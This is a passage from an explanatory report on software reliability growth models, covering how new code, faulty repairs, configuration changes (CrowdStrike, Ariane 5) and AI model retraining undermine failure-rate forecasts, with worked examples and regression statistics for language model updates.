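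Growth models use the failures from earlier in debugging as well as the quiet period at the end, but confirming very low failure rates with them would still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli showed this with data from Nagel's repeated debugging experiments. Program A1 failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it to the required level, about three failures in 10<sup>15</sup> inputs. The program would need 23 repairs, and at ten inputs per second the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues for another 17.

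In safety-critical software, the risk that the last repair made the program worse matters even when the reliability target is modest. Littlewood's conservative solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the repair. The n in 3/n therefore resets to zero with each repair.

### The case for using them anyway

Most software doesn't need to run for a billion hours without failing. Butler and Finelli were arguing about systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. Littlewood and Strigini were just as doubtful about such targets, but they thought growth models could give accurate forecasts in many cases where the reliability target was modest. They cited industrial experience in which later operation had confirmed forecasts made from test data. The test inputs have to match real use, though, because nobody knew how to test a program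 in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

Tandem Computers (1996) got credible results from the models when it measured testing by execution time, but not when it used calendar time or the number of test cases. Weekly totals were detailed enough for the models, and testers could count problem reports as they came in, without waiting for programmers to work out which ones described new faults. Managers could therefore use the forecasts during testing.

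Schneidewind (1997) was among the defenders who went further. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, he applied reliability predictions to the Space Shuttle's flight software, combined them with risk analysis, safety criteria and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that the predictions could increase trust in the software. This is weaker than claiming to have measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli's calculations don't contradict it.

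British nuclear regulators responded to this limit by capping how reliable a safety analysis could assume critical software to be. Draft guidance from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, set the cap at one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, supporting even that figure takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. A plant that needed better protection would have to get it from a separate safety system.

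## Why do the models fail when new code is released?

Commercial developers rarely stop adding code for long enough to debug their software thoroughly. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, called frozen code a "common and usually unwarranted assumption", and the system they studied gained a substantial amount of code during testing. The invented program with 100 equal faults is the easiest place to see how new code affects a forecast.

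### Forty new faults

After 90 repairs, the program has ten faults left, and the Jelinski–Moranda model correctly predicts 0.02 failures per hour. The developers then release new features whose code contains 40 more faults of the same size. The program now has 50 faults and fails 0.10 times per hour, five times the prediction, so the average wait for the next failure is ten hours instead of 50.

The 90 earlier failures happened before the new code existed, and their timing depended only on the original faults, so no analysis of them could have warned the tester. Even a tester who knew the original number of faults and their failure rate would have made the same mistake. A better forecast needs information about the release, such as how much code it changed. The standard model has no way to include this information, but *An Error Detection Model for Application During Software Development*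 (Moranda, 1981) adapts the model to a program that is still growing.

The tester could add the new failures to the old record. Suppose ten failures follow the release, and every wait between failures, before and after the release, equals its average. The ten failures take about 110 hours, and the old forecast was two failures in that time. Fitted to all 100 failures, the model estimates that the program started with 121 faults and now fails about 0.03 times per hour. The true rate is 0.08, because 40 faults remain. The estimate is too low because the model fits one falling line to a rate that fell, jumped and began to fall again, and the 90 old failures outweigh the ten new ones. Dividing the ten new failures by 110 hours gives 0.09, which is much closer. But an estimate from ten failures is typically off by about a third, and the tester has to discard nine-tenths of the record to make it.

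Assuming that all faults are equal can also understate the jump in the failure rate. If the faults varied in size, as in Littlewood's gamma model, debugging would have first removed the ones that cause failures most often. The ten remaining faults would average only 0.0002 failures per hour each, or 0.002 in total. Adding forty untested faults that average 0.002 each would raise the total to 0.082, about 40 times the earlier rate.

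### What triggers an outage

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down outages by trigger, using a sample of thousands of incident reports from 2010 to 2017. New program releases triggered 37 percent of the outages and configuration changes another 31 percent. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9 percent, and hardware 2 percent.

These figures are shares of outages, so they don't give the chance that any one release will cause trouble. They also don't separate the ways a release can cause trouble. New features may introduce faults, a repair may be wrong, or a change may expose a fault that was harmless before. A program can also start failing without any release if people begin to use it differently.

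New features are the simplest case, since new code contains new mistakes. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues studied a very large, long-lived system and found that a module's change history generally predicted its faults better than measurements of its code did. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), their model added up the contributions of all past changes, giving the most weight to large or recent ones.

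In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017), Memon, Gao and colleagues counted how often code changes broke things at Google. Over one month in 2016, more than 500,000 changes affected about 5.5 million automated tests. Many tests pass or fail erratically, for instance because a server is slow to respond. After setting those aside, the researchers found that 68,466 tests, or 1.23 percent, had detected a change that broke or fixed something. Files modified by three or more developers within a short time were significantly more likely to cause a breakage than files modified by two. In one case, based on the data, a developer had a 97 percent chance of breaking something by editing a Java file that 15 colleagues had modified in the past 30 days.

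Most of these breakages never reached users because the tests caught them. The count also leaves out mistakes that no test covers, and new features are the most likely to have gaps in testing. The count is better evidence of which changes are risky than of how many faults a release will add.

### Repairs that go wrong

The classical models allow changes only for repairs, but repairs often fail too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan et al., 2011) examined post-release repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled repairs were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made 27 percent of the incorrect repairs.

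*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones that roughly 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20 percent in very complex and badly structured programs. His estimate leaves out repairs that are incorrect only because they don't fully fix the original defect.

Repairs are most often wrong for concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program running at the same time act in a particular order. Yin and colleagues found that 39 percent of these repairs were incorrect. *VeriFix* (2025) cites studies in which nearly 70 percent were wrong at the first try, and explains that programmers usually test a repair only with the inputs that revealed the original bug. One faulty repair in its examples went unnoticed for two years. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes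 chains in which repairing one regression causes a second, and repairing the second may cause a third.

As Musa recognized, a growth model can accommodate failed repairs if they occur at a steady rate. Suppose one repair in five to the invented program fails, either by leaving the old fault in place or by adding a new one of equal size. After 90 repairs, 28 faults remain and cause 0.056 failures per hour, nearly three times the 0.02 expected with perfect repair. With enough data, the model would overestimate the original number of faults but still estimate the current failure rate correctly.

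A repair that adds a large fault is more dangerous. Suppose that late in debugging, a successful repair lowers the program's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.018 failures per hour. If the repair also introduces a fault that causes 0.05 failures per hour, the rate rises to 0.068, which undoes the last 24 repairs. The National Research Council concluded that growth models have "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. That seems too sweeping for small defects that arrive at a steady pace, but fair when a single bad repair can account for most of the failure rate.

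### A fault that waited five months

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world because of a fault that dated from February. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to version 7.11 of the company's monitoring program, which added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new feature listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike controlled the feature by sending out detection rules. At first, these rules and the 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it.

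One of the two rules sent on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. The program's list had no 21st value, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. A checking tool had approved the rule because the tool was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

A growth model gives each fault a constant failure rate. The CrowdStrike fault had a rate of zero for five months under the old rules, then under the new ones crashed a machine the next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind. Another year without a crash under the old rules would still have given no information about the fault. CrowdStrike describes the rules as configuration data, not code, so anyone who tracked only changes to the program would have seen the same version before and after the crash. Such cases seem to be common among serious outages, since configuration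 bugs were the most frequent cause of the really bad ones in *Reading postmortems*, a review of published incident reports.

### Old code on a faster rocket

Unchanged software can also fail in a new setting. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran almost the same software as those that had flown on 57 successful launches of its predecessor, Ariane 4, as Furniss reported in *Flight International*.

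The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a routine that aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

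Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the program to convert to another format, and the program had no protection against this. The engineers had identified seven variables with this risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed the other three could never get large enough to matter.

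The backup guidance unit shut down first, and the main unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket's main computer then treated that unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engines to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

By the 3/n rule, 57 successful launches show only that the chance of failure is below about 5 percent for launches like those 57. The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's path, so even 57,000 launches would have revealed no more about this fault. It did exceed the limit on Ariane 5's path, and simulations with the real flight data reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) mentions that tests and reviews during the programme had led to thousands of corrections. None of the tests ran the guidance unit along the path that Ariane 5 would fly.

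A new use can raise the failure rate by a large factor even when it doesn't make failure certain. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), starts from a limit on how bad a tested program can be. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each test. The chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is

λ(1 − λ)<sup>T</sup>.

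After T tests, a common fault would already have caused a failure, and a very rare one is unlikely to cause a failure on the next test. The chance that a fault goes undetected for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is highest when λ, its chance of causing a failure on any one test, is 1/(T + 1). Even then, the chance is less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program that started with N faults, the chance of failure on the next test is therefore below N/(eT), if programmers repair each fault as it appears and the use stays the same.

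Bishop applied this to a program that calculates a nuclear reactor's power and decides whether to shut the reactor down. It had 12 known faults, so after 10,000 tests the bound is about one failure in 2,300 runs. Bishop then measured how often each piece of code ran under different mixes of inputs, and used this to calculate how much the bound would grow if the mix changed after testing. When the tests used mostly mid-range values and the later use mostly extreme ones, the bound rose 346-fold, to about one failure in seven runs. The mid-range tests had never run six of the 140 pieces of code that could run. When the tests were spread evenly over the whole range, no change in the mix raised the bound by more than 21 percent.

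Measured failure rates for the 12 faults agreed with the theory. Switching from mid-range to evenly spread inputs made failures far more frequent, though still within the rescaled bound, and the opposite switch made them less frequent. The method assumes that a faulty piece of code fails in proportion to how often it runs, an assumption Bishop considered questionable. Ariane 5 is a counterexample. Its alignment routine ran for about as long after lift-off as on Ariane 4, and only the values had changed, so counting how often the code ran would not have revealed the problem.

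The error rate of an AI-written program can also depend on which inputs it receives. *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) analyses a short program written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and run on a million random inputs. The pattern of wrong answers suggested two groups of inputs, with an error about every 482 inputs in the smaller group and every 2,735 in the larger. Someone who used the program only for the smaller group would see five to six times as many errors as someone who used it only for the larger.

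### The saw-tooth

Between releases, the assumptions of the growth models can become roughly true again. Programmers repair the faults that users run into, and the failure rate falls roughly as the models predict until the next release raises it. Bishop calls this pattern a "saw-tooth". A change in how the software is used can also raise the failure rate. A commercial remote-controlled switch suddenly became less reliable early in its life, and Bishop suspects the cause was the move from field trials to full service. If the new use stays steady and programmers keep repairing faults, the bound eventually returns to where it would have been without the change.

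Whether the peaks get higher or lower depends on how many faults each release adds and how much use the program gets before the next one. Suppose each release of the invented program adds k faults, and users then run it for H hours. A fault goes unnoticed for that long with probability e<sup>−φH</sup>. If the program has P faults just after one release, it will on average have

Pe<sup>−φH</sup> + k

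just after the next. The number settles at k/(1 − e<sup>−φH</sup>). The peaks rise towards the corresponding failure rate if the program starts below it and fall towards it if the program starts above.

The table starts from the release that left the program with 50 faults and a failure rate of 0.10 per hour.

| Faults added per release | Hours of use between releases | Later peaks, in failures per hour | Long-run average rate |
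|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | Rise towards 0.127 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 1,000 | Fall towards 0.093 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 500 | Fall towards 0.063 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 100 | Fall towards 0.088 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 100 | Rise towards 0.44 | 0.40 |

The last column is the number of faults added divided by the hours between releases. With perfect repair, each fault causes one failure before it is removed, so in the long run failures occur as fast as developers add faults. Splitting one release with 40 faults into five with eight each makes the failure rate jump less at each release, but the average stays at 0.08 failures per hour. If one repair in five fails, the average rises to 0.10, because each fault causes 1.25 failures on average.

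These formulas count hours of use by all customers combined. A product with ten times as many customers completes the same debugging in a tenth of the calendar time, provided that customers report failures and the programmers keep up. Peaks will therefore tend to fall when a product's use grows faster than the number of faults its developers add, and to rise when the developers release larger changes, or release more often, without more use between releases.

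A developer can also limit how many people experience the peak. After July 2024, CrowdStrike began sending each new set of rules to a small group of machines first and to wider groups only if no problems appeared. A faulty set is still just as likely to crash any machine that receives it, but far fewer machines receive it before someone notices.

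## Can the models be repaired to allow for changing code?

The simplest repair gives new code a term of its own. Suppose the invented program starts with 100 equal faults and gains 40 more with new features at hour 500. The Goel–Okumoto formula applies to each group from the moment it arrives, so at any time t after the release the expected number of failures is

100(1 − e<sup>−0.002t</sup>) + 40(1 − e<sup>−0.002(t − 500)</sup>).

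By hour 1,000 this comes to about 112 failures. About 28 faults remain, and the program fails 0.057 times per hour. Without the second term, the forecast would be 14 faults and 0.027 failures per hour, less than half the true figures. The tester still has to find out how many faults the new code brought, which is 40 in this example. The published repairs differ mainly in how they estimate that number and whether they can do so before the failures occur.

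### Counting new lines

Dalal and McIntosh estimated it from the amount of new code. They studied a new release of a telecommunications system with about 7 million non-comment lines of code, of which about 400,000 were new or changed. To deliver sooner, the developers kept writing code during testing, and the testers received an updated program every night. At the end of each of 198 calendar days, the team recorded the faults found, the staff time spent on testing and the new or changed lines added so far. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reprints the whole record, and these rows come from it.

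| Staff days of testing | New or changed lines so far | Faults found so far | Faults found per staff day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 80,483 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 268 | 241,103 | 166 | 0.7 |
| 527 | 300,698 | 401 | 0.9 |
| 813 | 321,774 | 639 | 0.8 |
| 1,047 | 330,616 | 782 | 0.6 |
| 1,337 | 342,358 | 870 | 0.3 |

Testers found faults at an increasing rate for the first few hundred staff days. Miller's result rules this out when the code is fixed, use is steady and repair is perfect. Most of the new code arrived early, and its faults took time to appear.

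In Dalal and McIntosh's model, testers find each fault at an average rate of m per staff day. A batch of C new or changed lines brings a random number of faults that averages qC. If the program is expected to contain ℓ<sub>i</sub> faults after one update, the number to expect after the next is

ℓ<sub>i+1</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−m(t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i−1</sub>)</sup> + qC<sub>i</sub>.

This is the saw-tooth formula, except that the number of new faults, qC<sub>i</sub>, differs at each step in proportion to C<sub>i</sub>, which the team can count. The tester estimates only m, q and the initial number of faults from the record.

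The estimates were 41 faults at the start, an m of 0.002 and about 25 new faults per 10,000 lines. (The council prints q as 0.025 per line, but only 0.0025 is consistent with its explanation.) At the end of the record, an estimated 145 faults remained, or 4.2 per 10,000 new or changed lines. The council concluded that testing had removed 21 of every 25 faults, and that the developers should consider how to introduce fewer. The totals suggest a slightly higher rate of about 28 new faults per 10,000 lines, since the 870 faults found plus the 145 remaining, minus the 41 present at the start, come to 974 in 342,358 lines.

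Fitting the ordinary Goel–Okumoto curve, which ignores the line counts, to the same record gives a total of roughly 1,750 faults, so nearly 900 would remain instead of 145. The curve implies that testers should still have been finding about 0.45 faults per staff day at the end. They found 28 in the last 105 staff days, or 0.27 per day, and Dalal and McIntosh's estimates imply 0.29. Ignoring new code made this program look worse than it was, because the new code kept adding faults, which kept the curve from flattening. The same omission makes the invented program, whose forecast was made before the release, look better than it is.

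The council called the model's fit very good but added that proper validation requires new data. The 145 remaining faults also can't be converted directly into a failure rate for telephone companies, because the record measures testers' working time. A fault that testers find once in 500 staff days may affect customers every hour or never.

### When to stop testing a program that is still growing

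To help managers decide when to release the system, Dalal and McIntosh drew one chart of the running net benefit of testing and another of how much more testing the system needed. In 1988, Dalal and Colin Mallows had worked out a rule for when to stop testing a program with a fixed set of faults. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, a later note on their paper, explains the rule with an example.

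Let f be the cost of another day of testing, including the cost of delaying the release, and let c be the extra cost of repairing a fault after release instead of before. If R faults remain and testers find each at a rate of μ per day, another day of testing finds about Rμ faults and saves cRμ. Testing is worthwhile until that saving falls to f, which happens when R = f/(cμ). Nobody can observe R, so the rule uses the number of faults found so far, k. Testers should stop as soon as

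(f/c)(e<sup>μt</sup> − 1)/μ ≥ k.

The note simulates a program with 1,250 faults, in which a day of testing costs five times the added expense of a late repair. The rule stops testing after 82 days, when 989 faults have been found, and correctly estimates that 261 remain.

For the invented program, suppose an hour of testing costs one twenty-fifth of the extra cost of a late repair. Testing should then stop when 20 faults remain, which takes 805 hours without the new features and 1,173 hours with them. But a tester who applied the 1988 rule to the combined count of failures would stop too early, at about hour 925, with 33 faults left. The rule's estimate of the remaining faults is based on the assumption that every fault has been in the program from the beginning, but the 40 new ones have had much less time to cause failures.

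The telecommunications figures allow a similar calculation. With 145 faults left and m at 0.002, another staff day would find 0.29 faults, so finding one fault would take about 3.4 staff days. Stopping then made sense if finding a fault before release saved less than those staff days cost.

*Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software*, a follow-up to the 1988 paper, lets testers update their estimate of the fault-finding rate during testing, including when the rate drifts smoothly over time. That would suit a team gradually getting to know a program, but not a large release, which changes the failure rate suddenly.

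### Musa's adjusted failure times

Musa's method moves each recorded failure to the time when it would have occurred if the complete program had been there from the start. The tester then fits the classical model, unchanged, to the adjusted times.

By hour 500, the invented program should have failed about 63 times. If all 140 faults had been present from the start, it would have reached 63 failures in about 300 hours. The first 500 hours therefore count as 300, and each later hour counts in full. Hour 1,000 becomes hour 800, which gives the correct number of remaining faults, 140e<sup>−1.6</sup>, or about 28.

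To make the adjustment, the tester has to know that the finished program will contain 1.4 times as many faults as the first part. The usual assumption is that faults are proportional to code, so a program that grows by 40 percent gains 40 percent more faults. If the new code had half as many faults for its size as the old, it would add 20 faults, and about 21 would remain at hour 1,000 instead of the predicted 28.

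Moranda relied on a similar assumption in 1981, that programmers would write the rest of a program about as well as the first part. His version of the Jelinski–Moranda model estimates a program's quality from the part written first, using the times between detected errors and the number of errors per written instruction. Dalal and McIntosh have the advantage of a record that covers many batches of code, so they can estimate the number of faults per line from the data.

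### Repairs that add faults

Goel and Okumoto also extended the Jelinski–Moranda model to imperfect debugging. According to Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, in *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, the failure rate in this version depends on both the number of remaining faults and the probability that a repair fails. If each repair succeeds with probability p, the average rate before the i-th failure is

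φ[N − p(i − 1)].

The formula shows why the ordinary model can still fit when a steady share of repairs fail. With p = 0.8, the invented program's rate falls by 0.0016 per repair, exactly as it would with 125 faults of 0.0016 each and perfect repair. A team therefore needs a separate log of which repairs failed to estimate p.

Kapur, Pham and colleagues (2011) write in *Software Reliability Assessment with OR Applications* that allowing for imperfect debugging can give "absolutely different results". That is true of the estimated number of faults, which here changes from 125 to 100, but not of the forecast, as long as bad repairs remain as common as they were and add no unusually large faults.

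Other models include the faults that repairs introduce. *A Software Reliability Model Using Fault Removal Efficiency* reviews work by Li and Pham, who define the fault introduction rate as the number of new faults per corrected fault. Debugging never ends if every repair introduces a new fault.

None of this helps much with new features, because the number of faults they introduce depends on what the developers decided to build and has little to do with the number of earlier repairs. If earlier repairs had introduced the 40 faults at hour 500, each of the 63 repairs would have had to add 0.63 faults on average, and all the faults would have had to stay hidden until then.

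### Change-points

A change-point model lets its parameters jump at a particular time. In the simplest version, each fault causes failures at rate b<sub>1</sub> until time τ (tau) and at rate b<sub>2</sub> afterwards, so the expected number of failures by a later time t is

a(1 − e<sup>−b<sub>1</sub>τ − b<sub>2</sub>(t − τ)</sup>).

Kapur and colleagues list many possible reasons for a jump, including a new testing strategy, more complex functions under test, a different defect density, and changes in the testers' skill or motivation. They say such models are very accurate most of the time. This formula suits a test team that doubles its computing power but keeps measuring time in calendar days, because the team finds the same faults twice as fast.

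For new code, the formula changes the wrong parameter. The failure rate of the invented program jumps from 0.074 to 0.154 per hour at hour 500. If only b can change, the model reproduces the jump by making the 37 remaining original faults cause failures about twice as often. It then forecasts fewer than five remaining faults and 0.019 failures per hour at hour 1,000, but the true figures are 28 and 0.057. Ignoring the release would have given a better forecast. Letting the parameter a jump as well fixes this, but the tester then has one more quantity to estimate from the few failures since the release.

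It also takes time to detect a jump from failures. Over the 100 hours after the release, the tester would expect about seven failures from the old faults alone and about 14 with the new ones. Because the count varies by chance, the tester needs at least 12 failures to reject the old forecast at the usual 5 percent level. If the new faults are present, the chance of seeing that many within 100 hours is nearly three in four. This assumes that the tester knows when the change happened. A tester who has to search the record for τ needs stronger evidence, because a long record contains many short runs of failures that look like a jump.

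Change-point models are therefore more useful for explaining a past record than for approving a release. They can stop old data from distorting the estimate of the current failure rate, but only after users or testers have experienced the new failures.

### Faults that carry over between releases

Since about 2010, Kapur and others have developed models of the saw-tooth that follow a program through several releases. If r faults carry over and the new features add a, the expected number of failures in the first s hours of the new release is

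(a + r)(1 − e<sup>−bs</sup>).

For the invented program, r is about 37 and a is 40. After 500 hours of the new release, 28 faults remain, according to the formula at the beginning of this section. Some versions of the model also include imperfect debugging or a different curve for each release. *Software Reliability Growth Modeling Based on Fault Count Increment Due to Features* assumes that the failure count rises sharply each time developers add a feature.

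But many of these models treat a as an unknown to estimate from the new release's failures. In the first 100 hours, the invented program should fail about 14 times, give or take four. Even if a tester knew b and r exactly, their estimate of the number of new faults, which is actually 40, would typically be off by about 20. The estimate improves with time, but by the time it has improved, the developers may be about to release another version.

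A team can still use r to estimate how much releasing early would raise the new release's starting failure rate. If the first version had run for only 250 hours, 61 of its 100 faults would carry over, and the new release would start at about 0.20 failures per hour instead of 0.154.

### Fitting old releases and forecasting new ones

Researchers usually test multi-release models on releases that are already complete. *Multi-release software reliability assessment* (2023) proposes three models that differ in how testing gradually covers the code, and estimates their parameters from four releases by Tandem Computers. A close fit to those four releases is weak evidence that a model will predict a fifth, because adding parameters can only improve a model's best fit to the same data. A model with separate values of a and b for each of the four releases has eight parameters, but none of them is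 the value of a for the next release.

A stricter test would fit a model to the first three releases, forecast the fourth before looking at its failures, and score the forecast with the methods Abdel-Ghaly and Littlewood used. Few published studies have tested a model on a later release in this way. Dalal and McIntosh's result comes from a single release, and even a good forecast for its final weeks would not show that the next release would have the same number of faults per line.

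The forecast depends heavily on this fault density. At 25 faults per 10,000 lines, the invented program's 40 new faults would correspond to a release of 16,000 lines. A team that trusted this density could forecast 0.154 failures per hour before anyone ran the new version. If the true density could be anywhere from half to twice that, the release might bring 20 to 80 faults, and the forecast would range from 0.11 to 0.23 failures per hour.

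Lines of code are also an imperfect measure of change. The 1996 National Research Council panel pointed out that programmers had no agreed standard for counting them, and a single statement spread over two lines in the C language might count as one or two. A line that calculates an aircraft's speed can matter more than a thousand lines of help text. CrowdStrike's rules changed no lines of program code. The National Research Council's 2015 report describes models that use measures such as the complexity of code, the dependencies between its parts and the amount of recent change, and calls them effective predictors of quality. Such measures could give a better estimate of how many faults a release will bring. The 1996 panel suggested a compromise between using no such variables and using hundreds, because estimating the effect of each one requires data.

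Even an accurate count of new faults doesn't show how often users will trigger them. The blog Shape of Code (2026) argues that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible because researchers can rarely find out how many people use a program or what they do with it. This objection applies more to outsiders studying public bug reports than to a company that can measure use of its own product.

*Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025) uses deep learning to learn from other software projects, which could help when a program's own failure record is too short. But two projects with similar failure curves can have very different releases planned, so the forecast also needs information about the developers' planned changes.

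In 1996 the council's panel doubted that refining growth models further deserved much of statisticians' time. It preferred research that would help users check whether a model was predicting their own failures accurately. A company with changing code can begin such a check by recording, before each release, the number of changed lines and the number of faults it expects, and later comparing the forecast with the failures. If faults per 10,000 changed lines stay between 20 and 30 over ten releases, the company has good grounds for using 25 in the next forecast. If they range from 5 to 80, the line count will be of little use in forecasting the next release.

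## How does retraining an AI model differ from fixing a bug?

A programmer can fix Excel's display fault without changing the rest of the program. A developer who wants a language model to stop giving a certain kind of wrong answer usually trains it further, either on examples of better answers or with scores from a grader. This training adjusts weights that the model also uses to translate, write programs and refuse dangerous requests. The classical growth models, by contrast, assume that a repair affects only the fault it targets.

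### Faults that nobody can list

*A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) contrasts writing a program with searching for one. Engineers write ordinary software as source code, which is divided into units such as functions. In machine learning, an algorithm uses training data to search a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, so when it gives a wrong answer, there is usually no faulty line to find.

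An AI model has a failure rate like any other program, but its number of faults, N, has no clear meaning. One tester could count each group of similar wrong answers as a fault, but another might group them differently, and the next round of training could change which answers are wrong.

A developer also can't count on a correction to change only the behavior it targets. Further training might fix the targeted failure but also make ten others rarer and five more common. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, listed safe updating as an open problem in machine learning, partly because a model may forget what it had learned.

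Dalal and McIntosh forecast new faults from the number of changed lines. Retraining a model from scratch replaces all its weights, however much or little its behavior changes, so counting changed weights would be little help. A closer substitute is to measure how much the model's outputs have changed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions of small open models the same questions and compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text. They then tested whether such measures could predict which correct answers an update would make wrong.

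On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor. Comparing the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but no measure was best for every task or every update. All of these measures require running the new model, whereas a programmer can count changed lines before anyone runs the release.

Finally, growth models assume that enough testing and repair would bring the failure rate down to zero. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove. They point to a remedy that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds a second source of failures with a constant rate. If the removable part follows the Goel–Okumoto curve, the failure rate after t hours is

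abe<sup>−bt</sup> + c,

where c is the constant part. With a = 100, b = 0.002 and c = 0.03, the rate starts at 0.23 failures per hour, drops to 0.057 after 1,000 hours and to 0.034 after 2,000, and never goes below 0.03. Leaving out c would give 0.004 at 2,000 hours, about a ninth of the true figure. The extra term allows for errors that remain however long training goes on. But the total in this formula can only fall, and retraining can also raise it.

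### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose an update raises a model's score on 10,000 test cases from 90 to 92 percent, so that failures drop from 1,000 to 800. The update could have fixed 200 errors and broken nothing, or it could have done this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
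| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Here the update fixed 500 errors and created 300, so 300 of the updated model's 800 errors (37.5 percent) are new. People who had learned where the old version went wrong would not expect these errors. Researchers report such regressions either as a share of all cases (3 percent here) or as a share of the cases the old version got right (3.3 percent). The two figures differ more when the old version was often wrong.

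*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied regressions in image recognition, calling them "negative flips". It compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random values from which training started. Both copies classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 percent of the images and correct errors on just as many. Compiling the same source code twice normally produces programs with the same bugs. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused regressions on 3 percent of the images.

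Some regressions are likely whenever the new version still makes errors. If the errors of the two versions in the table were independent, the update would have broken 8 percent of the 9,000 earlier successes, or 720 cases instead of 300. Yan and colleagues divide the actual number of regressions by this expected number. For a smaller network trained twice in the same way, the ratio was about 30 percent, so the shared design and data prevented about 70 percent of the regressions expected from two unrelated networks with the same accuracy.

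The researchers also reduced regressions deliberately by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut regressions from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of all images, while the overall error rate stayed close to 30 percent.

### What updates to language models break

Sheng and Lu measured regressions in five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each table cell gives the change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

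| Update | Academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1; 29.3% lost | +3.1; 2.6% lost | +2.8; 13.5% lost |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% lost | +4.8; 8.1% lost | +2.2; 10.1% lost |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% lost | +12.7; 23.6% lost | +9.4; 14.0% lost |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% lost | +9.2; 4.2% lost | +8.5; 11.7% lost |
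| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% lost | +35.6; 4.9% lost | +15.0; 12.9% lost |

Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on the academic questions. About 428 answers changed from wrong to right, and 365 changed from right to wrong. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

The losses on academic questions probably overstate how much ability disappeared. The models had to answer without working through the questions first, and the old versions were right only 28 to 42 percent of the time, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Correct answers in which the old model had little confidence were disproportionately likely to be lost. In school arithmetic, where the models could work through each problem, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

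Commercial models vary just as widely. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0 percent of the grades went from right to wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2.3 percent did. The paper describes these figures as shares of the earlier model's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy results only as shares of all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini would have got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right.

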